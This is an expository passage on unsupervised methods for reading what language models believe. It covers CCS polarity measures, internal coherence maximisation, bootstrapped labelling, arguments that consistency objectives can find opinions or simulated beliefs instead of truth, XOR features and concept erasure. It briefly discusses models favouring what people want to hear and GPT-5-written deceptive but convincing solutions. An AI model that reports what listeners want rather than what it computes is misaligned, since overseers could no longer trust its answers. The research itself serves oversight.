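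The paper describes the method as CCS with an explicit polarity constraint. Yet the probe trains on the ordinary CCS loss, and the stated goal is to evaluate probes rather than improve them. In this it differs from the four-statement eigenproblem of Schouten and Bloem, which used polarity to find the directions themselves. The polarity measures come in only after training. Write p⁺ and p⁻ for the probe's outputs on the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and q⁺ and q⁻ for its outputs on the harmful one. The measures are

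polar consistency = ½ [(p⁺ − q⁻)² + (p⁻ − q⁺)²] · sign(p⁺ − q⁺) · sign(q⁻ − p⁻)
contradiction index = p⁺q⁺ + p⁻q⁻

A probe that accepts the safe statement should reject the harmful one, so p⁺ should be close to q⁻, and p⁻ close to q⁺. Ideally, polar consistency is therefore a small positive number. Polar consistency is negative if the probe favours the safe statement with one answer word and the harmful statement with the other. The contradiction index is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The first four rows below are examples from the paper, and the last two follow from the formulas.

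| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | q⁺ | q⁻ | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours safe statements | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours harmful statements | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear polarity | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Detects only the answer word | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.82 |
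| No information | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

A probe that detects only the answer word has a polar consistency of zero, which looks ideal, so the contradiction index is needed to identify it. Neither measure distinguishes a probe that favours safe statements from one that favours harmful ones.

Sadiekh and colleagues applied the measures to every layer of 16 models, from a BERT model with 110 million parameters to Gemma 2 with 9 billion. The probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. The larger models' median contradiction index at this level of accuracy was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 of a probe with no information.

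As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average. Switching between the two kinds of pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The probes were therefore responding to the negation and not just to harmful vocabulary. One version of DeBERTa, fine-tuned to detect hate speech, gave similar patterns with and without the real "not". Sadiekh and colleagues suggest that its representations may be more robust, but the probe may have relied on other words, many of which the control leaves in place. For example, the control pairs "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles" with "Women excel in leadership roles".

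The measures can therefore detect a probe that follows the answer word or ignores negation. They can't rule out a probe that tracks a feature such as social acceptability, which changes both when the statement changes from safe to harmful and when the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". A probe for what most people would approve of could have ideal scores on both measures, whatever answer the model itself has computed.

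### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents internal coherence maximisation (ICM), a method that uses no probe. ICM searches for a set of true-false labels and scores the set using the output probabilities of a pretrained model that has not been further trained as an assistant.

Let D be a set of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The first part of the score is mutual predictability:

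P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

One computes each term of this sum by putting the other examples and their labels in the prompt and reading off the probability the model assigns to yᵢ. Suppose one claim is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another is that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. When the first is labelled "true" in the prompt, the model assigns a high probability to "true" for the second. The sum is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model can learn from examples.

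"True" for every example is also such a pattern. The second part of the score, I(D), therefore counts contradictions, such as A being better than B and B being better than A. The full score is

U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

where α starts at 50 and is sometimes lowered to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

In this hypothetical example, 100 comparisons form 50 contradictory pairs, so exactly one claim in each pair is true. Each prompt also mentions a person who agrees with one of the two claims. The probabilities in the table are assumptions, and the other values are calculated from the formula with α = 50.

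| Labelling | Probability of each label given the others | α P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | −1,116 | 0 | −1,116 |
| "True" everywhere | 0.99 | −50 | 100 | −150 |
| Agrees with the person | 0.99 | −50 | 0 | −50 |

The sum I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. Even so, the penalty is too small here to make the uniform labelling score lower than the correct one. Wen and colleagues similarly found in practice that maximising U alone still left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly. Repairs would not change the labelling that follows the person's opinion, which contains no contradictions and has the highest score of the three.

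### How the search works

Trying every set of labels is infeasible, because even 100 examples have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets. ICM approximates the best set with a version of simulated annealing, a search that accepts some steps that lower the score early on and fewer later. It starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it picks an example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels. It then checks for contradictions with existing labels and chooses the consistent combination with the highest score, so a correct new label can overturn earlier mistakes.

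The algorithm keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and declines with the number of steps. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. In a test with 128 examples, the search needed between two and four steps per example.

Random initial labels seem to do little harm. Even when Wen and colleagues made all of the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. On Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses, the search almost always gave every example the same label when contradiction checks were removed, but this rarely happened on TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's performance.

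### Results against human labels

The main experiments used about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples per task. The tasks were judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca). Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on labels from different sources, using the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other two tasks. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The CCS column is for a linear probe, with the layer and sign that gave the best result.

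| Data set | Benchmark or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 (benchmark) | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 (benchmark) | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (human) | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, ICM comes within about a point of training on the correct answers. The only comparison with ordinary human labels is on Alpaca, where ICM does 2.5 points better. However, each Alpaca training label comes from one annotator, while each test label is the majority vote of four. ICM may therefore predict the typical human preference better than a single person does, which would not be evidence that it can go beyond human opinion.

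A task that people do badly provides better evidence. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, human annotators identified the man's post 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, the same accuracy as training on correct labels. ICM can therefore find answers that people often miss, at least when nothing in the prompt draws attention to a wrong answer.

Wen and colleagues also found that ICM's labels led to better results than equally accurate labels with random errors. They suspect that ICM's labels agree more closely with the model's understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors are systematic, and checking whether the labels are consistent with one another would not reveal them.

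They trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels, using a variant that replaces long prompts with fine-tuning. On average, it matched an assistant trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier summary of the project, reported that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart.

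Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM should fail. The model had to pick the better poem from each pair, where the better poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance. The correct labels are perfectly consistent with one another, but how the model judges poems has nothing to do with the sun, so nothing guided the search to those labels. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can elicit only concepts that are salient to the model.

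Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in their theory of such methods, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define coherence as the joint probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers. ICM optimises a close variant, in which the probability of each label depends on all the other labels instead of only the earlier ones. On their account, the supervision comes from pretraining. They prove that, within a certain family of methods, the worst-case guarantee is best when the model's prior is closest to the process that generates the right answers. The guarantee does not help if pretraining has made a false but coherent set of answers more probable than the true one.

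The experiments also suggest that optimising too much for coherence can reduce accuracy. In early runs, a one-billion-parameter Llama model sometimes settled on coherent but inaccurate solutions to GSM8K problems. Mixing in samples from the starting context made this less common, and average accuracy then rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds. Accuracy at the best round of each run averaged 46%, but identifying that round requires labels.

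### Simpler bootstrapping

Much of ICM's gain can be achieved without its search. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested its components separately in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026). In their main alternative, bootstrapped few-shot labelling, the model first labels items without seeing any examples. Some of these items, half labelled true and half labelled false, then serve as examples in the next prompts, and the model labels again. The consistent version also resolves contradictions after each round by keeping the answer the model is most confident in.

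Each method's score is the share of the performance gap it closes between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. For fine-tuning, the gap is between the original model and one fine-tuned on correct labels. The ranges span the results on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

| Labels | Prompting gap recovered | Fine-tuning gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the prompt | 53–93% | 62–96% |
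| Consistent bootstrapping | 83–100% | 91–99% |

(For fine-tuning, the first row uses the labels that the model predicted after seeing random ones.) Random labels work surprisingly well. Examples show the model the format and subject of the task even when their labels are worthless. On Alpaca, prompting with one randomly labeled example scored within a percentage point of prompting with correct labels. The gap was larger on GSM8K, where the model scored about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones, and bootstrapping needed at least two rounds to close much of the difference.

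These results are for about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, accuracy from fine-tuning on correct labels rose by roughly ten points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues think that training on more correct labels teaches the model something new, which training on its own labels cannot do. They did not test ICM at the larger size, so it has been shown to match correct labels only on small training sets.

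They also found that the TruthfulQA experiment leaks information about the correct labels, because its consistency rule uses them to group answers. Answers that are both false must receive the same label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and London, Rome and Moscow are among the wrong answers. If a model correctly labels one of them false, the rule makes it label the others false too. The TruthfulQA result is therefore the weakest evidence for ICM, despite its high accuracy.

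ICM was also hard to reproduce. With the official code and original settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. ICM's compute also grows with the square of the number of examples, while bootstrapping's grows linearly.

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried a linear probe based on mutual predictability, and it performed about as well as CCS. They think this makes sense because both methods reward a wide margin between the two classes. Wen and colleagues had presented mutual predictability as an answer to the objection that many prominent features satisfy logical consistency. But if mutual predictability works like the confidence term of CCS, it also favours whatever feature separates the examples most clearly.

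Requiring answers to predict one another may still exclude some patterns that compete with truth. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest and deceptive solutions to groups of related mathematics problems. The deceptive solutions were wrong but meant to convince. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities, but the honest solutions in a group raised one another's probability more. Persuasiveness was a weaker pattern across problems than correctness. A shared misconception could be a stronger one, because its wrong answers also predict one another.

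In a forum discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a mentor of the follow-up project wrote that the method's value for eliciting latent knowledge will depend on cases where a model knows what people want to hear but believes something else. Neither ICM nor bootstrapping protects against labels that follow what people want to hear. Canavan and colleagues found that bootstrapping loses accuracy when a character in the prompt agrees with one of the answers.

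## Why a good score does not single out truth

For each of these methods, one can invent another feature that scores at least as well as truth. Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023 that such features arise across targets and data sets. They proved that any way of answering the questions, right or wrong, can minimize the CCS loss. They also wrote prompts that led CCS and similar methods to find something other than truth.

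### The argument in steps

Burns and colleagues motivated CCS by claiming that truth is one of the few features in a model that obey the logic of negation. On this view, a probe with a low loss has probably found truth. Farquhar and colleagues dispute this argument.

1. If the logic in the loss is what picks out truth, probes that track something else should have a higher loss.
2. They need not. For any yes-no labelling of the questions, some probe has the lowest possible loss and gives exactly those answers.
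3. What the search finds therefore depends on other things, such as the prompt, the model, the optimiser and the form of the probe.
4. Nobody has a principled reason to expect these to favour truth, and in experiments they often favour whatever feature is most prominent.
5. Further consistency requirements are unlikely to help, because a capable model also represents what other people and characters believe, and those beliefs can be just as consistent.

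The second step is a theorem, the fourth is based on experiments, and the fifth is a prediction about future methods. None of these steps requires knowledge to be inconsistent, but in a forum post that accompanied the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt that it is consistent. They argue that even approximating coherent probabilities is so demanding that a dangerously capable system may be easier to build than one with a mostly coherent model of the world.

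### Two theorems

As before, let p be the probe's output on the "Yes" text of a pair and q its output on the "No" text. Let h assign 1 (for "yes") or 0 (for "no") to each question in any way at all, for instance by tossing a coin. The first theorem states that the probe with p = h and q = 1 − h has a loss of zero and gives the answers h. The proof consists of putting these outputs into the formulas:

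consistency: (p + q − 1)² = (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0
confidence: [min{h, 1 − h}]² = 0, because one of the two numbers is 0
answer: ½ [p + 1 − q] = ½ [h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h

Four questions can be labelled in 2⁴ = 16 ways, so 16 different probes have a perfect score, but only one of them labels every question correctly.

The outputs of a real probe never quite reach 0 or 1, because the sigmoid only approaches them. The second theorem covers this case, using the symmetric version of the loss. It states that one can turn any probe into another with exactly the same loss and any answers one likes. Wherever the probe already gives the desired answer, leave both outputs alone. Wherever it does not, replace p by 1 − p and q by 1 − q. The consistency term stays the same, since

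(1 − p) + (1 − q) − 1 = −(p + q − 1)

and squaring removes the minus sign. The symmetric confidence term takes the smallest of p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q, and the replacement only reorders these four numbers. The average output changes from p̃ to 1 − p̃, so the answer flips (ignoring exact ties at 0.5).

In the table below, a probe that tracks truth becomes one that reproduces four coin tosses. Each pair of outputs lists "Yes" first.

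| Question | Right answer | Outputs of the truth probe | Coin toss | Outputs after the change | Loss before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0.9, 0.2 | Yes | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 0.2, 0.7 | Yes | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Is seven a prime number? | Yes | 0.8, 0.1 | No | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Does ice sink in water? | No | 0.1, 0.9 | No | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.01 |

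Both probes have an average loss of 0.025. Under the original 2022 loss they would differ slightly, at 0.033 and 0.053, but only because that loss favours low outputs. If the coin probe's outputs had been the lower ones, it would have had the lower loss.

The theorems show only that these rival probes exist. They let a probe assign any two numbers to each question, whereas a linear probe has to produce all its outputs from one direction θ. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express a given rival, and that training may not find the rival even if a linear probe can express it. In the forum post, they add that the burden of proof should lie with those who think linear probes find knowledge, since nobody has shown that they should find it rather than many other things as well.

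Requiring the probe to be linear excludes few labellings of a small training set. With n pairs and more than 2n dimensions, there is usually a θ that gives the training activations any chosen projections, as long as these average zero within each normalised group. Any labelling that contains both a "yes" and a "no" then fits the training pairs almost perfectly. Linearity matters much more on new questions. A direction fitted to random labels will answer them arbitrarily, so a rival to truth that generalises has to be something the model represents.

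### The same symmetry in the variants

The proof of the second theorem uses few details of CCS, so it carries over to most of the variants. Let a and b be the projections of the "Yes" and "No" activations. Reversing the sign of both for any subset of the questions reverses the answers to those questions but leaves a² + b² and ab unchanged. Since V is the mean of a² + b² and C is the mean of ab, every target built from V and C keeps its value, including the midpoint-displacement loss at any λ and both forms of relative contrast.

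In the earlier example with four questions, the truth direction has a = (1, −1, 1, −1) and b = −a. Reversing the signs for the second and third questions gives a = (1, 1, −1, −1), which is the pattern of agreement with the stated opinion. V is still 2 and C is still −1.

CRC-TPC and VINC use variances and covariances, which subtract the means first, so the symmetry is exact for them only if the means stay at zero. Reversing only the second question gives a = (1, 1, 1, −1), whose mean is 0.5 and whose variance is 0.75 instead of 1. These targets therefore give slightly better scores to labellings with equal numbers of each answer, whether or not the labels are correct. This does not affect rival labellings that a linear probe can express, because after normalisation the projections on every direction average zero.

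The invariance term of VINC doesn't break the symmetry either. If all the wordings of a question change sign together, the spread of their scores stays the same. Only the optional supervised term breaks the symmetry, since it uses labels. Bimodal salience search lacks the exact symmetry, but its absence doesn't favour truth. Suppose the correct projections of four displacements are −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1, which give a ratio of 0.005. Reversing the signs of the first and third produces two groups with no spread and a ratio of zero, so the wrong labelling scores better than the correct one.

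The equivalent in contrast-consistent ranking is to exchange scores between items. The pairwise objective, averaged over a whole list, depends only on the gaps between the scores, so all 24 orders of four countries can give the same value of the objective. Internal coherence maximisation differs because the probability of a label depends on the text it belongs to, but this means that the pretrained model's expectations determine which labels score best.

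For the linear methods, the choice between truth and a rival depends only on whether some direction in the activations expresses the rival and how large the projections onto that direction are. Ratio-relative contrast ignores the size of the projections, so it gives truth the same score as any rival that a direction expresses.

### A random word

To see which feature these methods find in practice, Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments with Chinchilla, T5-11B (which Burns and colleagues had also used) and T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions). They trained CCS, PCA (CRC-TPC) and k-means with fifty random seeds each and reported the results for every seed, not just the one with the lowest loss. In each experiment, the ordinary and altered conditions differed only in the prompt.

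The first experiment used pairs of texts containing the same IMDb film review, followed by a sentence that called the review positive in one text and negative in the other. Both texts then ended with the same added word, which was "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. On Chinchilla, all three methods fell from high accuracy to 50% on sentiment. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word. The CCS runs, which differed only in the probe's starting point, split into two groups, and many of the runs identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

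A supervised probe could still classify the sentiment, so the information remained in the activations. The effect depended on which feature was more prominent. On DBpedia, a data set about the topics of short texts, truth still accounted for the most variance in Chinchilla's activations, followed by the added word. PCA and k-means still did well there, while CCS sometimes found truth and sometimes the added word. The added word affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other two models, though CCS still found the word in some runs.

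Nobody would add such words to a real data set, but it may already contain patterns that its makers haven't noticed, such as whether a question begins with "What" or "Why". The experiment gives no reason to think that a search would ignore these patterns.

### How the word gets through normalisation

This result is puzzling at first because a probe that only detected "Banana" would give the same output for both texts of a pair, which the consistency term penalises heavily. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) describes doubting for this reason that the result was possible.

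Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, replied that the probe learns a combination of the word and the answer. This combination is the product wy, where w is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and y is 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative".

| End of the text | Answer, y | Word, w | Combination, wy |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | −1 | −1 |
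| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Normalisation turns every entry in the column for y into zero. Subtracting the averages doesn't change wy, because half the reviews have each word, so wy already averages zero among both the "positive" and the "negative" texts. The two texts of every pair have opposite values of wy, as the loss requires, and a probe using wy classifies every review with "Banana" as "positive" and every review with "Shed" as "negative".

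Such a combination is an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two things is true. A linear probe cannot compute it from the directions for the word and the answer alone, because the four possible cases form the corners of a square and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The explanation therefore works only if the model represents the XOR along a separate direction.

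Marks found it very implausible that models would represent the XOR of arbitrary pairs of features along a separate direction. Shah suggested that they might, because this third direction lets later layers read off any logical function of the two features linearly. The XOR may be especially useful after a "Yes" or "No", since whether the answer is correct is the XOR of the answer word and the truth of the preceding statement.

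Marks then ran experiments to refute the claim, but the results confirmed it. The texts were statements about the locations of cities. Half were negated, and each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", chosen at random. In the middle layers of LLaMA-2-13B, a supervised linear probe could identify almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (their XOR), a combination with no obvious use. It still could after Marks centred the negated and the other statements separately, as the normalisation in CCS would. When the model's weights were shuffled, probes could still identify the separate features but not the XOR, which suggests that the XOR comes from what the model has learned and not just from having many dimensions.

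These results make Shah's explanation credible, but they don't show that XORs are always prominent. The negation lay along the first principal component and the name along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. Another researcher tried a similar test on a different model and reached at most 75% accuracy on the XOR. The added word in the Banana experiment was unusually prominent because Farquhar and colleagues read the activations at the last token, which was part of that word.

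A stronger normalisation would not obviously help, because the feature that CCS should find in film reviews is also an XOR, between the review's sentiment and the answer word. A normalisation that removed every combination of the answer word with another feature would also remove truth.

### Alice's opinions

In the second experiment, the distracting feature was an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave the review, a sentence stating her randomly assigned view, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the question "What do you think?" and the two possible answers.

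On Chinchilla, all three methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict the review's sentiment. CCS no longer split into two groups, and the problem appeared at every layer tested. One sentence from Alice was enough to cause the failure in Chinchilla and T5-11B. In T5-FLAN-XXL it took several repetitions, and Farquhar and colleagues used five in the main test of that model. They suspect that instruction tuning made it more robust.

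They caution that the probe may have tracked Alice's belief or may only have checked whether the word in her sentence matched the word in the answer. The prompt also makes the result harder to interpret. Both answers have the form "I think it is positive", and everyone in the story copies Alice, so within the story "I think it is positive" is a true report whenever Alice thinks so. The experiment shows that a stated opinion can determine what the search finds, but it is weaker evidence that the probe ignored truth, because the sentence being judged was partly about opinions.

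In the third experiment, the prompt contained no opinion about the test item. The task was to choose the topic of a text from two options. The prompt included three examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the text was about a company, along with an explanation that she dislikes capitalism and avoids the word "company". Half the test items were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to fix the sign of each probe, so a probe that tracked Alice's answers instead of the truth would be right about animals and films but wrong about companies.

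Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla did this, but PCA and k-means stayed accurate on companies, and the effect did not appear clearly in the other models. On T5-11B the CCS probes seemed mostly to detect if a text was about a company, whether or not the prompt included the anti-capitalist Alice. On T5-FLAN-XXL accuracy stayed high throughout. Here too the answers had the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'", so a probe that predicts Alice's opinion may be right about the completed sentence.

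This experiment comes closest to testing the main worry, that a method will find a belief the model attributes to someone without the text stating it. Its result is also the most fragile, because the effect appeared with only one method on one model. Farquhar and colleagues also wrote statements that implied a political outlook associated with mistaken beliefs, to see whether CCS would find those beliefs, but the probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. They mention bugs and the limits of Chinchilla as possible reasons. Most of them still put the probability that CCS can find such beliefs at 90 to 95%, and one put it at 75%, which seems high given how little direct evidence they had. Later attempts to reproduce the opinion effects have partly failed, though Canavan and colleagues still found a related weakness in 2026.

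### Prompt wording, and agreement between methods

In the remaining experiments, which added no distraction, Farquhar and colleagues compared a plain prompt with two others on TruthfulQA. One told a "Professor Smith" to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths, and the other gave the same instructions without the professor. On Chinchilla, both prompts with instructions improved accuracy over the plain prompt, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences on the other two models were less systematic, and T5-11B mostly performed at chance.

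A method that detects knowledge may still depend on such instructions, although Farquhar and colleagues argue that it should not. CCS can find truth only if the model evaluates the statement while processing it, and an instruction to be careful may make it do so. They are right, however, about the practical problem. Someone without labels could not know that the plain prompt was the worse one, and choosing the prompt by its accuracy would make the method partly supervised.

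The last experiment is the source of the finding, described earlier, that CCS and PCA agree more often than independent methods of equal accuracy would. If two methods are right 90% and 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the questions. CCS and PCA exceeded the corresponding figure in every case. Farquhar and colleagues infer that future methods with other motivations may behave similarly. That inference is weak, because two methods that both track truth would also agree more often than independent ones if they failed on the same hard questions.

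### Which requirement excludes which rival

The fifth step of the argument concerns methods that impose requirements beyond negation. The table shows which of the requirements discussed so far rules out each kind of rival.

| Rival | Negation | Paraphrase invariance | Relative contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word by itself | Excludes it | Only if rewordings change the word | Excludes it |
| Random word combined with the answer | No | Only if rewordings change the word | No |
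| Agreement with a stated opinion | No | No | No |
| Common human belief | No | Rarely | No |
| Belief of a simulated expert | No | No | No |

A random word is the easiest distraction to exclude, since only its combination with the answer satisfies both negation and relative contrast. Paraphrases can exclude that combination if some wordings of a question contain "Banana" and others "Shed", but not if the word is part of the question and appears in every wording. Farquhar and colleagues also expect better methods to avoid distractions this trivial.

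Rewording a question doesn't change an opinion stated in the prompt. One could write each prompt twice, with Alice's opinion reversed in the second version, and require the same score for both. The reversal would change the sign of agreement with Alice without changing the truth. But the two prompts would not be paraphrases, since they report different opinions, and the method works only for opinions that somebody has noticed.

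Common human beliefs can be consistent without being true, and editing a sentence does not remove them. People who believe that we use only a tenth of our brain will deny that we use all of it, usually however the question is worded. Paraphrase invariance might penalise answers that sometimes change with the wording, as when a treatment with 90% survival sounds better than one with 10% mortality. A stricter logical requirement could also help where people accept two statements but reject what follows from them. Neither would exclude a misconception that is both stable and coherent. High accuracy on questions that people get right cannot rule out a human simulator either, because it would also answer those questions correctly.

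Simulated experts' beliefs are even harder to distinguish from the model's own. A model that predicts text by many kinds of writers can predict better by representing what a careful scientist would think, and such a scientist is consistent under negation, rewording and inference. Farquhar and colleagues add that the simulated mind need not be human. A very capable system might represent an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong only about the point in question, because imagining oneself mistaken is a useful way to reason. Consistency requirements alone would not separate that agent's beliefs from the system's own.

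### How many candidates there are

Truth may still be identifiable when other features also score well, if there are only a few of them. Collin Burns, first author of the CCS paper, argued in 2022 that a future model would consistently represent only a handful of features resembling truth, such as what it believes itself and what a human would say. Researchers could find one such direction, then look for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until none was left. Choosing among them would typically take only one to three more bits of information. Burns thought even ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

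Burns also proposed a way to tell the model's own belief from human opinion without labels. On questions too hard for any person, the feature for human opinion should fall between "yes" and "no", while the feature for the model's own belief should be close to one of them. This is a reasonable way to identify ordinary human opinion, but a simulated expert could also be confident on these questions. The method also requires scores that reflect real uncertainty, and a CCS probe's outputs need not reflect it.

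Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list of candidates would be short. Language models can represent far more features than they have dimensions, and representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps them predict internet text. Some candidates may also appear only under particular prompts, so a search with one prompt might miss the model's own knowledge. Even with a complete list, it is unclear how to check which candidate is the right one if all of them are plausible.

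Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a candidate. Suppose a model gave each of d facts its own perpendicular direction, with the true answer at 1 and the false one at −1. Adding the d directions together, each with either sign, gives 2ᵈ perfectly consistent directions, which is more than a million for twenty facts. Most of these sums mix unrelated facts and do not correspond to anything the model computes as a unit, and a model with limited parameters could not compute exponentially many separate features. The model may therefore represent only a small number of beliefs, but a search that relies on the score still has to choose among all the directions that score well.

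Neither side has counted the candidates in a real model. In 2023 Farquhar and colleagues were more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help to implement alignment strategies, but only 70% confident of the same for unsupervised consistency methods in general. They name three results that would change their minds: evidence that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from knowledge it simulates, a loss designed in a way that gives strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge, or an objective test of whether that knowledge is among the features found. In July 2024 Vikrant Varma, speaking for the group, suggested looking for the first by studying models' internal mechanisms. The third bears most directly on their disagreement with Burns and colleagues, because a probe for the beliefs of a well-informed simulated person could have produced the same accuracy on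 questions that people had labelled.

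## Removing unwanted features before the search

None of the targets discussed so far separates truth from another feature that also flips between the two statements in every pair. An alternative is to keep the target and remove that feature from the activations before the search. Normalisation already does this for the answer word. LEACE does it for any labelled attribute, and cluster normalisation attempts it without labels.

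### Erasing a known attribute

*LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", removes from activations all linear information about an attribute, such as which answer or template a text contains. Afterwards, no linear classifier can predict the attribute on the fitting data better than a constant guess. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the attribute.

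By this criterion, subtracting separate averages from the "Yes" and "No" texts also erases the answer word. But the subtraction requires knowing which group each new text belongs to. LEACE uses labels only once, to fit a formula that then applies to any text:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that covary with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from x. Of all the linear edits that erase the attribute, this one changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance.

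The edit can be small in practice. Erasing gender from a BERT model's representations of short biographies left logistic regression unable to predict gender better than chance, but lowered its accuracy at predicting the person's profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%. A non-linear classifier might still recover the erased attribute, but this matters less here because CCS and CRC-TPC are linear.

EleutherAI could use LEACE before the VINC-S search because it knew which answer and which paraphrase each text contained. LEACE needs such labels, so it can't be used to remove a pattern that researchers haven't noticed.

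The labels must also describe the right attribute. In the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, the probes apparently used a combination of the added word and the answer. This combination averages zero among the "Banana" texts and among the "Shed" texts, so LEACE would not remove it if given labels for the word alone. Labelling all four combinations of word and answer would remove it, erasing at most three dimensions in total. This would leave truth in place, because each of the four groups contains about as many true texts as false ones.

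Erasure is harder when the attribute is correlated with truth. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in image models, including for chest X-rays where a visible chest tube is strongly associated with the diagnosis. They prove that erasing the attribute from the data as a whole either destroys the linear signal for the diagnosis or leaves the attribute detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

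The same applies to truth and opinions. Suppose a person's opinion is right 80% of the time, and the activations have one coordinate for truth and one for agreement with the opinion, each equal to 1 or −1. The correlation between the two is 0.6. LEACE sets the agreement coordinate to zero and subtracts 0.6 times its original value from the truth coordinate.

| Text | Truth coordinate before | Truth coordinate after |
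|---|---|---|
| True, agrees with the opinion | 1 | 0.4 |
| True, disagrees | 1 | 1.6 |
| False, agrees | −1 | −1.6 |
| False, disagrees | −1 | −0.4 |

The texts that agree and the texts that disagree now each average zero, but a classifier can still tell them apart among the true texts. The texts at 0.4 and −0.4 have also moved closer to the boundary, where noise can more easily push them across. As a remedy, He and colleagues erase the attribute separately within each diagnosis, which requires labels for both the attribute and the diagnosis. Doing the same here would require labels for truth, which an unsupervised search is supposed to do without.

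### Cluster normalisation step by step

Laurito and colleagues replace the labels with clusters that an algorithm finds in the activations. Their procedure has four steps.

1. For each contrast pair, average the two activations at the last token of a chosen layer.
2. Sort these averages into clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones. It determines the number of clusters itself. Laurito and colleagues required at least five pairs per cluster.
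3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "Yes" activations from every "Yes" activation and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "No" activations.
4. Train CCS, CRC-TPC or any other unsupervised probe on the result.

In the earlier example, "Yes" raised a coordinate by 3 for cooking and by 1 for law, so subtracting 2 everywhere left a difference between the topics. If the clusters separate cooking from law, the method subtracts 3 for cooking and 1 for law, which removes the effect of "Yes" from both.

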